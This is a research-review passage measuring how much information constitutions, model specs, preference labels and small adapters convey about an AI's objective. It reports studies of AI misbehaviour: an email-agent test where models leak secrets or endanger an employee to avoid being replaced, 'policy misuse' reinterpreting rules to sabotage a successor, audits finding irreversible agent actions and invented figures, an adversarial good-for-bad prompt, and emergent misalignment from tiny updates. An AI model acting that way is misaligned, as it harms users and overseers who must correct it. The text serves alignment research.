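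The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then measured the best improvement each could achieve by choosing among up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest model with clean labels, a curve based on √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in results, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. These results clearly rule out √M and M. They don't distinguish between √(log M) and log M at this size, although √(log M) fitted significantly better for the larger reward models with clean labels. The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts, and the curve reflects the variety of prompts as well as the number of labels.

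This model also explains how a performance curve can flatten while each new label remains fully informative. If the M comparisons involve separate pairs and the judge never errs, the labels carry M bits about the rewards, because the result of one comparison reveals nothing about the next. Performance, however, can grow no faster than √(log M). Going from 600 labels to 300,000 therefore provides 500 times as many bits but raises √(log M) by only 40%.

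## Experiments that vary the length and content of a specification

A designer who wants short answers can collect thousands of preference labels in which the shorter response wins, or can write "keep answers short". The instruction takes far fewer bits than the labels, but it works only if the model already understands English and knows roughly what counts as short. Several groups have tested how much a written specification adds to what a model already knows by changing the specification and comparing the results. Their specifications range from three words to about 300,000 characters, and behaviour often changes much less than length does.

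### The size of a published specification

The web page of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* has about 200,000 characters, including a summary, acknowledgements and navigation text. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts the document itself at more than 35,000 tokens, or about 140,000 to 175,000 characters at four or five characters per token. English prose compresses to about one bit per character, so the constitution contains roughly 140,000 to 200,000 bits, or 18 to 25 kilobytes. A good language model could compress it further, to between 35,000 and 105,000 bits at the one to three bits per token that Thinking Machines and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative give for language-model training data.

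These totals are close to the upper bounds for other kinds of feedback. The labels in HelpSteer3-Preference hold at most about 105,000 bits, and Thinking Machines' reinforcement learning run on MATH supplied at most 320,000. In one example, the theorem of Marklund and colleagues required at least 2.3 million bits about the designer's preferences. The constitution would supply less than a tenth of that even if every raw bit concerned those preferences, and most of those bits only record a choice of wording.

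Training can store a long document in a model's weights. In late 2025, as Willison recounts, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values that was not in its prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used it in training, and Anthropic later released it in full as the constitution. But a model that can recite a document may not act on it, so the number of bits it has memorised is a poor measure of what it has learned about the objective.

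### Counting requirements instead of characters

*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* (Jakkli, Nanda and Rajamanoharan, 2026) uses a different unit, the testable requirement. It splits Anthropic's constitution into 205 requirements and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197. For the constitution, that is one requirement for every 700 to 1,000 characters. The count depends on how finely the text is divided, since a ban on lying and on misleading by omission could be one requirement or two.

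Requirements don't convert into bits at a fixed rate. A reader who already had the list of 205 requirements would need at most 205 bits, one per requirement, to learn which ones the designer endorsed. A reader without the list would also have to learn what each requirement is, which might take a few bits for a familiar requirement, such as a ban on inventing figures, and hundreds for one that reflects a company's particular circumstances.

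The researchers used the requirements to audit models. An AI agent called Petri invented situations and pressured the model in multi-turn conversations to break a requirement. A separate search looked for simpler failures, within a single exchange, that Petri missed. The researchers then checked the suspect conversations against the specification and compared their findings with the developer's published report on the model.

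They audited seven models against each document. Violations of Anthropic's constitution fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Violations of the Model Spec fell from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2, and the severity of the worst failure fell from 10 out of 10 to 7. Many of the remaining failures happened when a business had told the model to play a character and a user asked whether it was an AI. Others involved agents taking irreversible actions, or models giving invented figures with false precision.

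The audit can't show why violations fell. The newer models may have learned more from the documents, improved through other training, or recognised that they were in a test. A model can also meet many of the requirements without having seen the document, because ordinary ideas about honesty already cover them. To find out what a document contributes, researchers have to change it and train or prompt a model again.

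### One general principle against a detailed list

Kundu, Bai and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023). They used constitutional AI, in which a language model produces the preference labels by judging which of two responses better fits a written principle.

One set had four principles targeting each of five traits: stated desires for power, survival, self-replication and a personal identity, and a tendency to take risks. The other set expressed a single idea, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The researchers wrote nine versions of this idea, about 1,000 characters in all, and picked one at random for each comparison, so the set was longer than the one sentence people often associate with the study.

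In the most tightly controlled test, two reward models trained on the same questions and responses, and only the principles behind the labels differed. The researchers checked how often each model scored a harmless answer above a risky one. The model trained with the general principle came close to the one trained with specific principles on some traits, but on the desire for a personal identity it favoured the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less connected to the good of humanity. An AI could insist on having an identity without obviously harming anyone, so a designer who objects to this has to state that explicitly.

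The general principle seemed to work only in the largest reward model, which had 175 billion parameters, and not in the next largest, which had 52 billion. The specific principles also worked much better in the larger model. The same 1,000 characters therefore had very different effects on models of different sizes, which is one reason to doubt that a text has a fixed amount of value content.

Kundu and colleagues next added human helpfulness labels to the general reward model's training data and used the model to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers judged this assistant almost as harmless as one trained with a conventional constitution about harmful content. It also expressed much less desire for power or survival. Without the helpfulness labels, the assistant became evasive after about 250 updates.

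The assistants also learned behavior that nobody had written down. On questions about beliefs, desires and politics, they almost always declined to express a preference. When asked whether it would say that a country should welcome immigrants, one replied that people should decide such issues and that AI systems should not express opinions on them. None of the nine versions of the principle mentions political neutrality. This is an example of the problem OpenAI raises about very short goals. People disagree about how an AI should handle politics, and because the designers had not decided, the answer was left to the model. Kundu and colleagues consider leaving moral questions to an opaque model a significant drawback of short constitutions.

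The researchers also supplied information outside the principles. They wrote 44 questions about the five traits, which a model used as examples to generate 97,706 more about those traits and similar ones. They gave the labelling model worked examples of its task, and they started reinforcement learning from a model that had already been trained on human labels. Their choice to ask about power and survival also carries information about what they worry about. The experiment therefore shows that a short principle can replace a longer list when much of the surrounding information stays the same, but not that 1,000 characters are enough to specify a harmless assistant.

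### Short and long constitutions for robots

Because training is expensive, a study that trains a new model for each document can compare only a few. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) compared 339 constitutions without training, by placing each one in the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model was also given a situation, such as a robot cooking for a customer, and an instruction, such as leaving the kitchen with the stove on. It had to decide whether the instruction violated the constitution. An answer counted as correct if it matched people's judgement of whether the instruction was undesirable.

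The model was right 86.3% of the time when its constitution was the three words "Do no harm", and 83.6% of the time when it had no constitution. Without a constitution there was nothing to violate, so the researchers instead asked whether the instruction was undesirable, a question they consider more ambiguous. Some of the 2.7-point difference may therefore come from the change of question.

Another baseline is a one-line text named "You Decide", which leaves the decision to the model but keeps the question about violations. The model scored 76.1% with it. The three words therefore raised the score by about 3 points or about 10, depending on the baseline. In either case, most of the knowledge needed to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones came from the model.

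The researchers also tried an adversarial prompt, which told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but to keep following its constitution strictly. The table gives some of the results.

| Constitution | Characters | Correct, normal prompt | Correct, adversarial prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (different question) | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
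| Nine principles from Anthropic | 559 | 86.4% | 69.8% |
| The Three Laws after ten rounds of amendment | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| 128 rules based on images | 12,520 | 85.6% | 63.4% |
| 32 rules based on science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 rules based on images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

An 800-fold increase in the specification's length made little difference with the normal prompt. The benchmark has about 1,100 human labels, so a score near 85% has a standard error of about one percentage point. The highest of the 339 scores is also probably partly due to luck.

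With the adversarial prompt, longer constitutions usually did better. Sermanet and colleagues explain this with the example of "Do not exit the fenced area", a rule that a model can check without judging what is good. A model that has swapped harmful and harmless can't apply "Do no harm" correctly. They propose the average of the two scores as a rough measure of how much useful information a constitution contains.

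This average measures something narrower than information about the objective, because the adversarial score reflects how far a constitution can guide the model without relying on words like "good" and "harm". Without a constitution, the model scored 33.6% under the adversarial prompt, well below the 50% expected from guessing. To score that far below chance, it must still have identified the undesirable instructions and reversed its answers.

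Length also predicts that score poorly. The two constitutions with about 12,500 characters differ by 15.5 points. Amending Asimov's laws tripled their length and lowered the score from 65.1% to 54.0%.

*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) repeated the comparison with dilemmas from science fiction, such as whether a spacecraft's computer should let an astronaut back in. With the normal prompt, a 30-character constitution, "Do what is best for humanity", scored 91.0%, and one with 309,457 characters scored 91.5%. The test had 189 answers on which all the human raters agreed, so the difference is one answer. With the adversarial prompt, the short constitution scored 44.4% and the long one 92.3%. The long constitution had an advantage here because its rules came from other science fiction stories.

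Gemini wrote most of the long constitutions, from images or its memory of science fiction, and then had to apply them. Like other synthetic data, these texts can make information easier to use but can't add to it. When the model writes a specific rule in advance, it records a judgement that it would otherwise have to make under the adversarial prompt. A 300,000-character constitution of this kind may contain very little information from the designer.

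### Removing overlapping principles

Long lists of principles are often repetitive, so a shorter list might work just as well. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 58 principles from an earlier Anthropic constitution. It used lists that people had already written, whereas other researchers extract principles from preference data.

To find overlaps, the researchers had the eight-billion-parameter model Llama-3-8B choose between two responses according to each principle. Two principles that lead to the same choices in most conversations probably overlap. The researchers built a network linking principles that led to similar choices, looked for clusters, and kept 15 principles that were well connected within stable clusters and did not duplicate one another. They then trained one model on 11,230 conversations with principles drawn at random from all 58, and another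 on the same conversations with principles drawn from the 15.

| Test | Starting model | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting attempts to bypass safety training (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
| Excessive caution (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
| Handling requests for misuse (higher is better) | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |

The shorter list did better on two of the three safety tests and slightly worse on the third. Scores for general knowledge and mathematics were almost the same. Most of the 43 discarded principles therefore added little that these tests could detect.

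Overlap between the principles is one of at least three possible explanations. Another is that the model applying the principles may have had trouble telling them apart. In a broader test with 185 principles, its choices matched people's preferences only 57.8% of the time on average, or about 0.02 bits per choice if both answers are equally common. The best principle reached 62.5% and the worst 51.1%. If the principle has little effect on which response a model picks, very different principles will look redundant.

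Each principle on the long list also guided fewer training conversations, about 190 on average compared with about 750 for each principle on the short list. The short list may have done well partly because the model saw more examples of each principle.

Kyrychenko and colleagues also checked how well the trained models followed each of the 58 principles. Llama-3-8B picked the trained models' responses over the starting model's only 45.5% of the time for the long list and 45.9% for the short one. By this measure, training made the models slightly worse at following their principles overall. They improved on principles about avoiding something, such as aggression, and got worse on broad positive ones, such as putting humanity first.

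The two models had very similar strengths and weaknesses, even on principles that only one of them had trained on. Only the long list included caution about medical advice, yet the judge preferred the short-list model's responses on that principle 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for the long-list model. Both lists may have taught the models to be cautious in general. If so, the number of principles on a list is a poor measure of how many separate things a model learns from it.

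### Documents that change what examples teach

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a training stage between pretraining and the usual fine-tuning on demonstrations, which are conversations in which the assistant behaves as the specification requires. In this stage, called midtraining, the model learns to predict varied synthetic documents that discuss the specification and the reasons behind it. This approach is more direct than prompting a model with a constitution, which tests how the model applies the text, or using a constitution to produce labels, which tests what survives the labelling.

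An experiment on cheese preferences illustrates the method. Two copies of Llama 3.1-8B were each trained on documents about a different specification. Both specifications described the same preferences among cheeses, but one explained them by the value of affordable and accessible things, and the other by a fondness for American culture. Both copies were then trained on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie.

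The researchers tested the copies on subjects unrelated to cheese. The copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion. The copy trained on the pro-American documents endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly.

The cheese conversations fit both explanations equally well, so on their own they carry no information about which one the designer intended. If both are equally likely, the choice between them is worth one bit, and that bit came from the documents. The conversations still contributed to the result, plausibly because the documents tied each cheese preference to a value, so training that strengthened the preference also strengthened the value. How much a model learns about an objective from a set of demonstrations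 therefore depends on what it learned earlier, and cannot be measured from the demonstrations alone.

Li and colleagues then tested the method on a more serious problem, in which a model works as a company's email agent and discovers from its messages that the company may replace it. It has opportunities to prevent this by doing harm, such as by leaking confidential information or endangering an employee. The specification for this experiment explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why an agent with limited knowledge should not assume that good ends justify harmful means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. The demonstrations were ordinary conversations with a single question and answer, very unlike the test.

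Midtraining followed by demonstrations reduced the average rate of harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Demonstrations alone, even with the assistant's reasoning written out, left the rates at 48% and 14%. Midtraining alone was also much less effective than the combination.

The researchers next varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the amount of midtraining fixed. Models with midtraining did better at every number of demonstrations. With midtraining, Qwen2.5-32B matched the results of demonstrations alone using about 40 times fewer demonstrations. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times fewer without written reasoning and 10 times fewer with it. These results come from a single training run per condition. With the most demonstrations and written reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero harmful behaviour whether or not it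 had midtraining, so the test was too easy to show any remaining difference.

### What 41 million tokens add

Midtraining reduced the number of demonstrations needed 60-fold, but it did not reduce the total training text by as much, because midtraining itself used 41 million tokens, more than a thousand times the length of Claude's constitution. If a demonstration averages 500 tokens, the largest set, with 80,000 demonstrations, contains about 40 million tokens, so midtraining may add as much text as it removes.

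The synthetic documents repeat the specification's content in many forms and apply it to new situations, so the experiment measures the combined effect of the specification and this expansion. A short specification could do well because the model that writes the documents fills in what the specification leaves out, as the judging model did in the experiments by Kundu and colleagues.

Some of the improvement may also have little to do with the specification. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) examines how adding text about AI behaviour during midtraining affects misalignment. The text included fictional stories with well-behaved AIs and was not about any particular specification. Such text can also change misalignment rates, usually early in midtraining, and it has a larger effect when added late in training than when added early. In one case, which the paper describes as unexpected, a model became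 much less misaligned during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of documents about misaligned AIs was the same as in pretraining.

The fall from 68% to 5% could therefore come partly from exposure to so much favourable text about AI, or from the additional training itself. Neither explains the result of the cheese experiment, where both copies had the same kind of training but learned different values, so the content of the documents clearly mattered there. But that experiment doesn't show how much of the reduction in harmful behaviour depended on the content of the other specification. A comparison with 41 million tokens of general stories about well-behaved AIs would help to separate the effect of that content from the effects of favourable text and additional training.

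### Reasons against extra rules at the same length

A longer specification usually differs in content too, so comparing a short document with a long one can't show whether length or content made the difference. Li and colleagues addressed this problem in an experiment on a long-standing disagreement about how to write specifications.

Anthropic generally prefers to explain its reasons and cultivate good judgement. Its constitution acknowledges that clear rules are more predictable and make a model harder to manipulate into behaving badly, which fits the adversarial results with robot constitutions. But it also warns that a model can learn the wrong lesson from an unexplained rule. For example, a model that must always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about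 the people it talks to. One could argue, however, that values are too vague to constrain a model in unfamiliar situations, and that more detailed rules would cover more of those situations.

The researchers wrote three specifications based on the same five rules. The first contained only the rules. The second added the reasons and values behind each rule. The third divided each rule into many subrules to match the second in length. They then trained Qwen models on each specification, using the same number of tokens of midtraining documents and demonstrations for each.

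Both additions reduced harmful behaviour in the email-agent test. The researchers also read the models' reasoning and found a failure they call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action. For example, an agent might cite a rule about protecting the company as grounds for sabotaging its own replacement.

| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
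|---|---|---|
| Five rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Five rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Five rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

The last two specifications had the same length and the same amount of training text, so any difference in results must come from their content or how well the researchers wrote it. For Qwen2.5-32B, reasons removed nine-tenths of the policy misuse and subrules removed two-fifths. One explanation is that a reason rules out many misreadings at once, including some the author never thought of, while a subrule covers only the cases it names. A reason could therefore be the more efficient message for a reader that can work out its consequences, even though the two documents contain similar numbers of raw bits.

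The evidence for this is still narrow. It comes from five rules, one family of models and a test about self-preservation, where the motive for breaking a rule is unusually clear. Reasons might help less with arbitrary conventions, such as which date format to use, because a model can't deduce the convention from the reason for having one.

The comparison between the five bare rules and the two longer specifications also does not isolate the effect of length. All three specifications had equal amounts of training text, so the training documents about the five bare rules had less material to cover and probably repeated it more often. A fourth specification that restated the five rules at greater length, without adding reasons or subrules, would show whether length alone helps.

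## How small a change to a model can hold what training taught

Some researchers look for the shortest program or smallest update that makes a pretrained model behave as well as a fully trained one, rather than measuring the labels, rewards and documents used in training. The size of that program or update is an upper bound on the information training had to add. If a 500-byte program can replace gigabytes of training text, the behaviour required at most 500 bytes beyond what the model already contained. Proposals to bound the information in inborn human values by the length of the genome rely on the same reasoning.

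Researchers have mostly debated this idea as the superficial alignment hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues proposed it in 2023, after finding that 1,000 examples could turn a pretrained model into a good assistant. The hypothesis is that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. Critics replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving long after the first few examples, and that retraining only a model's output layer is not enough for mathematics. The two sides were partly arguing about different claims, because nobody had defined "knowledge" or specified how little training counts as superficial.

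### The shortest program that reaches a given score

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, by Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, replaces these vague terms with a length in bits. A task consists of possible inputs, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring outputs. The complexity of a task T at performance δ is the length of the shortest program whose average score is at least δ:

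C(T_δ) = min { length of P : score of P on T ≥ δ }

This measure is the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score, whereas Kolmogorov complexity requires the program to print one particular string. Lowering the target can only reduce this length or leave it unchanged.

A program that solved 90% of grade-school maths problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it would have to understand English and plan a solution. It can be much shorter if it may call on a pretrained model with weights θ. The conditional version measures this:

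C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P on T ≥ δ, when P can use θ }

The difference between the two complexities is how much information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks have high complexity without the model and low complexity with it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured only the complexity with the model, because finding a short program for such tasks without a pretrained model is too hard. They also found no principled cutoff for "superficial", so they reported a curve of program lengths and scores.

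They built their programs in three ways. Some contain a prompt that the model reads before each question, with solved examples and sometimes an explanation of the task. Others contain training examples and train the model on them before it answers anything. The rest contain the weights of an adapter that the researchers trained beforehand. They compressed the prompts and training examples using the model's predictions, so text the model predicts well takes few bits. Adapter weights take 16 bits each, except in a variant that learns how many weights to keep and how precisely to store them.

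Earlier work had treated small datasets, small adapters and good prompts as separate arguments for the hypothesis. When program length was measured in bits, prompts generally scored best among the shortest programs, compressed examples did best at medium lengths, and adapters among the longest.

### From 500 bytes to six gigabytes

The experiments used three open models, SmolLM3 (three billion parameters) and two sizes of Olmo3. The tests were grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), English-to-French translation, and IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys rules such as using only lower-case letters or avoiding commas. Before adaptation, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the maths problems.

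| Pretrained model | Test | Program length (bits) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | Maths | 4,358 | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B | Maths | 1.2 million | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | Translation | 3,992 | 34.4 (from 22.6) on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations |
| Olmo3-7B | Maths | 5 million | 67.6%, its best |
| Olmo3-7B | Instruction following | 25 million | 68.5%, its best |
| SmolLM3 | Maths | 50 billion | 58.4%, its best |

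The program in the first row is 545 bytes long, about the size of a short paragraph. The bound in the last row gives almost no information, because 50 billion bits is roughly enough to store all three billion of SmolLM3's weights at 16 bits each, so the "program" is simply the retrained model.

For instruction following, the three models reached their best scores with programs of roughly 10 to 25 million bits, or one to three megabytes. That is 50 to 700 times the estimated raw bits in Claude's constitution, although the objective, "obey the user's formatting rules", fits on one line. The length therefore mostly reflects how hard it is to get a pretrained model to follow the rules reliably, rather than how hard the objective is to describe. It is also only an upper bound on the length of the shortest program that would work. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried and failed to find shorter programs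 by combining a few training examples with a few trained weights. The curve may be close to the true minimum, or this combination may just not work well.

By definition, the count excludes the pretrained model and all Python libraries, including one that uses a language model to compress text. It also excludes the resources used to find the program. An adapter may have learned from all 395,000 maths examples in the training set, but only its weights count towards the length. The result therefore puts an upper limit on how much information the adapted model needs to keep, but not on how much the developer needs to collect.

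But the count includes the script that loads and runs the model, which takes between 2,080 and 8,376 bits depending on the method. So at least 48% of the 4,358-bit program is ordinary code, leaving at most about 2,280 bits for anything about mathematics.

Related research on delta compression shrinks the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. According to Vergara-Browne and colleagues, *BitDelta* (2024) reduced this difference to about one bit per parameter with little loss of performance. For SmolLM3, that would be three billion bits. The compressed maths training set takes up about 30 million bits, and anyone who has the pretrained model and the training set can repeat the fine-tuning, so one bit per parameter is about 100 times more than necessary in this case.

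### Where the bits go in post-training

The researchers repeated the measurements on the post-trained versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B. Programs of about 10,000 bits were now enough to get close to the best score on maths or instruction following. The best scores also rose. SmolLM3's went from 58.4% to 82.8% on maths and from 49.6% to 70.5% on instruction following.

This doesn't mean that 10,000 bits would turn a pretrained model into an equally good assistant. If θ₀ is the pretrained model and θ₁ the post-trained one, then

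C(T_δ | θ₀) ≤ C(T_δ | θ₁) + K(θ₁ | θ₀) + constant

One way to reach the score from the pretrained model is to rebuild the post-trained model and then run the short program. The 10,000 bits cover only the short program. The complexity of the post-trained model given the pretrained one may be far larger, and Olmo3's developers used about 180 gigabytes of data in post-training. For both models, the post-training data included training material for the same two tests, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge could partly explain the result.

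The same caution applies to any short instruction that works well on a finished assistant. "Be helpful and safe" may be enough for a model whose developers have already trained it at length on what they mean by those words.

### Thirteen parameters

The smallest update so far comes from reinforcement learning. Even a rank-1 adapter for an eight-billion-parameter model has about three million numbers. Morris and colleagues devised a method called TinyLoRA that can reduce this to one. It changes each weight matrix W as follows:

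W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

Here U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions in W, and the P matrices are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the coefficients v, which many layers can share, so thirteen coefficients can change matrices throughout the model, but only in the few ways that the random matrices allow.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained, on the 7,500 training problems in GSM8K. The model reached 91% on the test problems with 13 trained parameters of 16 bits each, or 208 bits in total, and 95% with 120 parameters. Supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83% and 84% with the same numbers of parameters, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. One would expect this if supervised training has to store the incidental wording of the solutions along with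 the method.

The model went through the 7,500 problems three times and made four attempts at each one every time, so it received 90,000 pass/fail rewards. These could carry at most 90,000 bits, and probably carried fewer because most attempts succeeded. If the pass rate rose from 76% to 91% during training, the average reward carried between 0.44 and 0.80 bits, for a total of roughly 40,000 to 70,000 bits. The finished update holds at most 208 bits, about half a percent of the lower figure, so nearly all the information in the rewards was either redundant or lost.

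The 13 parameters may hold even less than 208 bits. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured storage by training models on random text, where any compression must come from memorising, and found that full fine-tuning stores 3.95 bits per parameter. At that rate, 13 parameters would hold about 51 bits, although the rate might differ for a tiny adapter. However, the 208 bits do not include the code that applies the update, and even the shortest script that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used is ten times that size.

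Most of the 90,000 rewards also seem to have been unnecessary. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of adapter on ten models and compared reinforcement learning with a different search method. The search loads a candidate set of coefficients, records how many randomly chosen problems the model solves, fits a statistical model to all the results so far, and uses it to choose the next candidate. On models with seven to eight billion parameters, using four or fewer adapter parameters, the search overtook the final accuracy of reinforcement learning after about 2,000 attempts on average, while reinforcement learning used 101,000. Part of the advantage came from directly optimising the accuracy of the model's most likely answer, which the reinforcement learning method can't do. But 2,000 pass/fail results hold at most 2,000 bits, so the amount of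 feedback a method uses can be a very poor guide to the amount the task requires.

An update this small can't have memorised the answers to 7,500 problems, so whatever it contains must apply to many of them. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses this by training TinyLoRA adapters and deriving guarantees about their performance on new problems from how far the update can be compressed.

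Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. That may be right for this model, but a small update does not rule out new ability. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, trained all the weights of a 24-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning and let it try each competition problem up to 128 times. If training had only taught the model to pick its better answers more often, the original model should have caught up as the number of attempts grew, but it stayed 13 to 30 points behind. Description length can't show whether an ability is new, because it measures the bits in a program and not the computation that the program sets off.

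### How much did the 13 parameters improve the model?

The paper gives two scores for the model before training, and the size of the gain depends on which one is used. In the text, the untrained model solves 76% of the GSM8K problems, so reaching 91% is a gain of 15 points and removes more than 60% of the errors. In a table of results, the untrained model scores 88.2%, so reaching 91% is a gain of about 3 points and removes about a quarter of the errors.

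Morris and colleagues took their table's baselines from Zeng and colleagues, whose table gives 88.2% for the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, not the Instruct version. The scores on the other five tests also match Zeng and colleagues' figures for the pretrained model, as do the scores for full fine-tuning. So either Morris and colleagues mislabeled their table and all its rows describe the pretrained model, or they compared small updates to one model with full training of another. In the second case, the claim that 196 parameters keep 87% of the gain from full training would mean little.

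The developers' *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 91.6% for the untrained Instruct model on GSM8K, slightly higher than its score after training with 13 parameters.

| Untrained score on GSM8K | Where it comes from | Gain on reaching 91% |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | Text of Morris and colleagues | 15 points |
| 88.2% | Their table, from Zeng and colleagues' pretrained model | 2.8 points |
| 91.6% | *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, Instruct model | −0.6 points |

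These scores come from different test set-ups, and the prompts and the rules for extracting answers can affect scores a lot. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, measured 77.6% for a frozen Qwen2.5-7B, about ten points below the figure from Zeng and colleagues. The 15-point gain may therefore be real within Morris and colleagues' set-up. But if the same model can score 91.6% without training when given the right prompt, much of the gain could come from learning to present answers as the test expects. Learning that would take very few bits, so it would no longer be surprising that 208 bits were enough.

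The whole effect is unlikely to be an artefact, because Kulkarni and colleagues measured scores the same way before and after training, and also found that tiny adapters keep much of the gain from larger ones on Qwen2.5-7B. The main doubt is how much 208 bits can improve a model's mathematics.

### The same lesson in different models

The size of the smallest sufficient update depends on the model. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance. With fewer than five trained parameters, Llama barely improved. They mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Larger models also needed smaller updates, in absolute terms, to get within 5% of what full training achieved.

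David and colleagues studied this dependence directly. They trained adapters, compressed them to various sizes without further training, and measured how much of the improvement survived. If L₀ is the frozen model's error on held-out text, L₁ its error with the full adapter, and Lᵣ its error with an adapter compressed to size r, the share of the gain that remains is

(L₀ − Lᵣ) / (L₀ − L₁)

The "behavioral rate" is the smallest update size at which this share is at least 90%. It rose when the training data contained more distinct material, even though the amount of training stayed the same. But the same datasets had different rates in different models, and a dataset that needed a larger update than another in one model could need a smaller one in the next. The researchers conclude that the rate depends on both the dataset and the model, so more careful measurement would not make it a property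 of the data alone.

The compression method also matters. At about one bit per number, a scheme designed to reproduce the adapter's weights as accurately as possible kept 3% of the improvement, while a simpler scheme with slightly larger errors kept 86%.

Compression can even improve a model. In one experiment, David and colleagues paired each maths question with the correct final answer but with the worked reasoning from a different question. Training on these pairs lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 77.6% to 23.7%. When they heavily compressed the resulting adapter, accuracy rose to 82.9%, above the original 77.6%. The harm was concentrated in a few strong directions of the update, which compression weakened. Simply shrinking the update also recovered much of the accuracy. The smallest update that scores well may therefore leave out some of what training taught, including harmful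 lessons.

### How far the results reach values

None of these tests measures values. Vergara-Browne and colleagues write of "adapting" a model to a task instead of "aligning" it, to avoid confusion with AI safety research, and Morris and colleagues limit their conclusions to mathematics. The right answer to a maths problem also follows from information already in the model, which is not true of many questions of value.

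The advantage of reinforcement learning in the 13-parameter experiment might not carry over to information that exists only in the designer's head. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* tested whether models could learn two-digit secrets. Supervised training stored 92% of the bits in the secrets, and reinforcement learning stored none. A company's decision about how its assistant should handle a disputed political question is in some ways more like a secret than like a maths problem.

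Small updates can be enough for training on human preferences. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes work in which reinforcement learning from human feedback with adapters matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning of a seven-billion-parameter Llama model. This result does not show how small the adapters could be.

Some of the evidence comes from training that makes models worse. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models trained on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues then produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced this result in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by training on risky financial advice. They asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each,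 and counted the coherent answers that an AI judge rated as badly misaligned.

A rank-1 adapter for one weight matrix in this model has about 6,000 to 19,000 numbers, depending on the matrix. At 16 bits each, that is about 100,000 to 300,000 bits, which is an upper bound on the change needed to produce the bad behaviour. The forum post *emergent misalignment on a budget* describes a smaller change to a 32-billion-parameter model. It used a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activity, which was extracted from an adapter for a single layer. The vector has 5,120 numbers, or about 82,000 bits, and only partly reproduced the misalignment.

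These bounds are probably very loose, because a sentence in a prompt can have a similar effect. The adversarial prompt that Sermanet and colleagues used, which told a model to treat good as bad, compresses to a few hundred bits at most. If a model can already tell good answers from bad ones, a single bit could in principle switch which it treats as good, so the size of the switch doesn't measure how much information the distinction contains. Most of that information was already in the model from pretraining and post-training.

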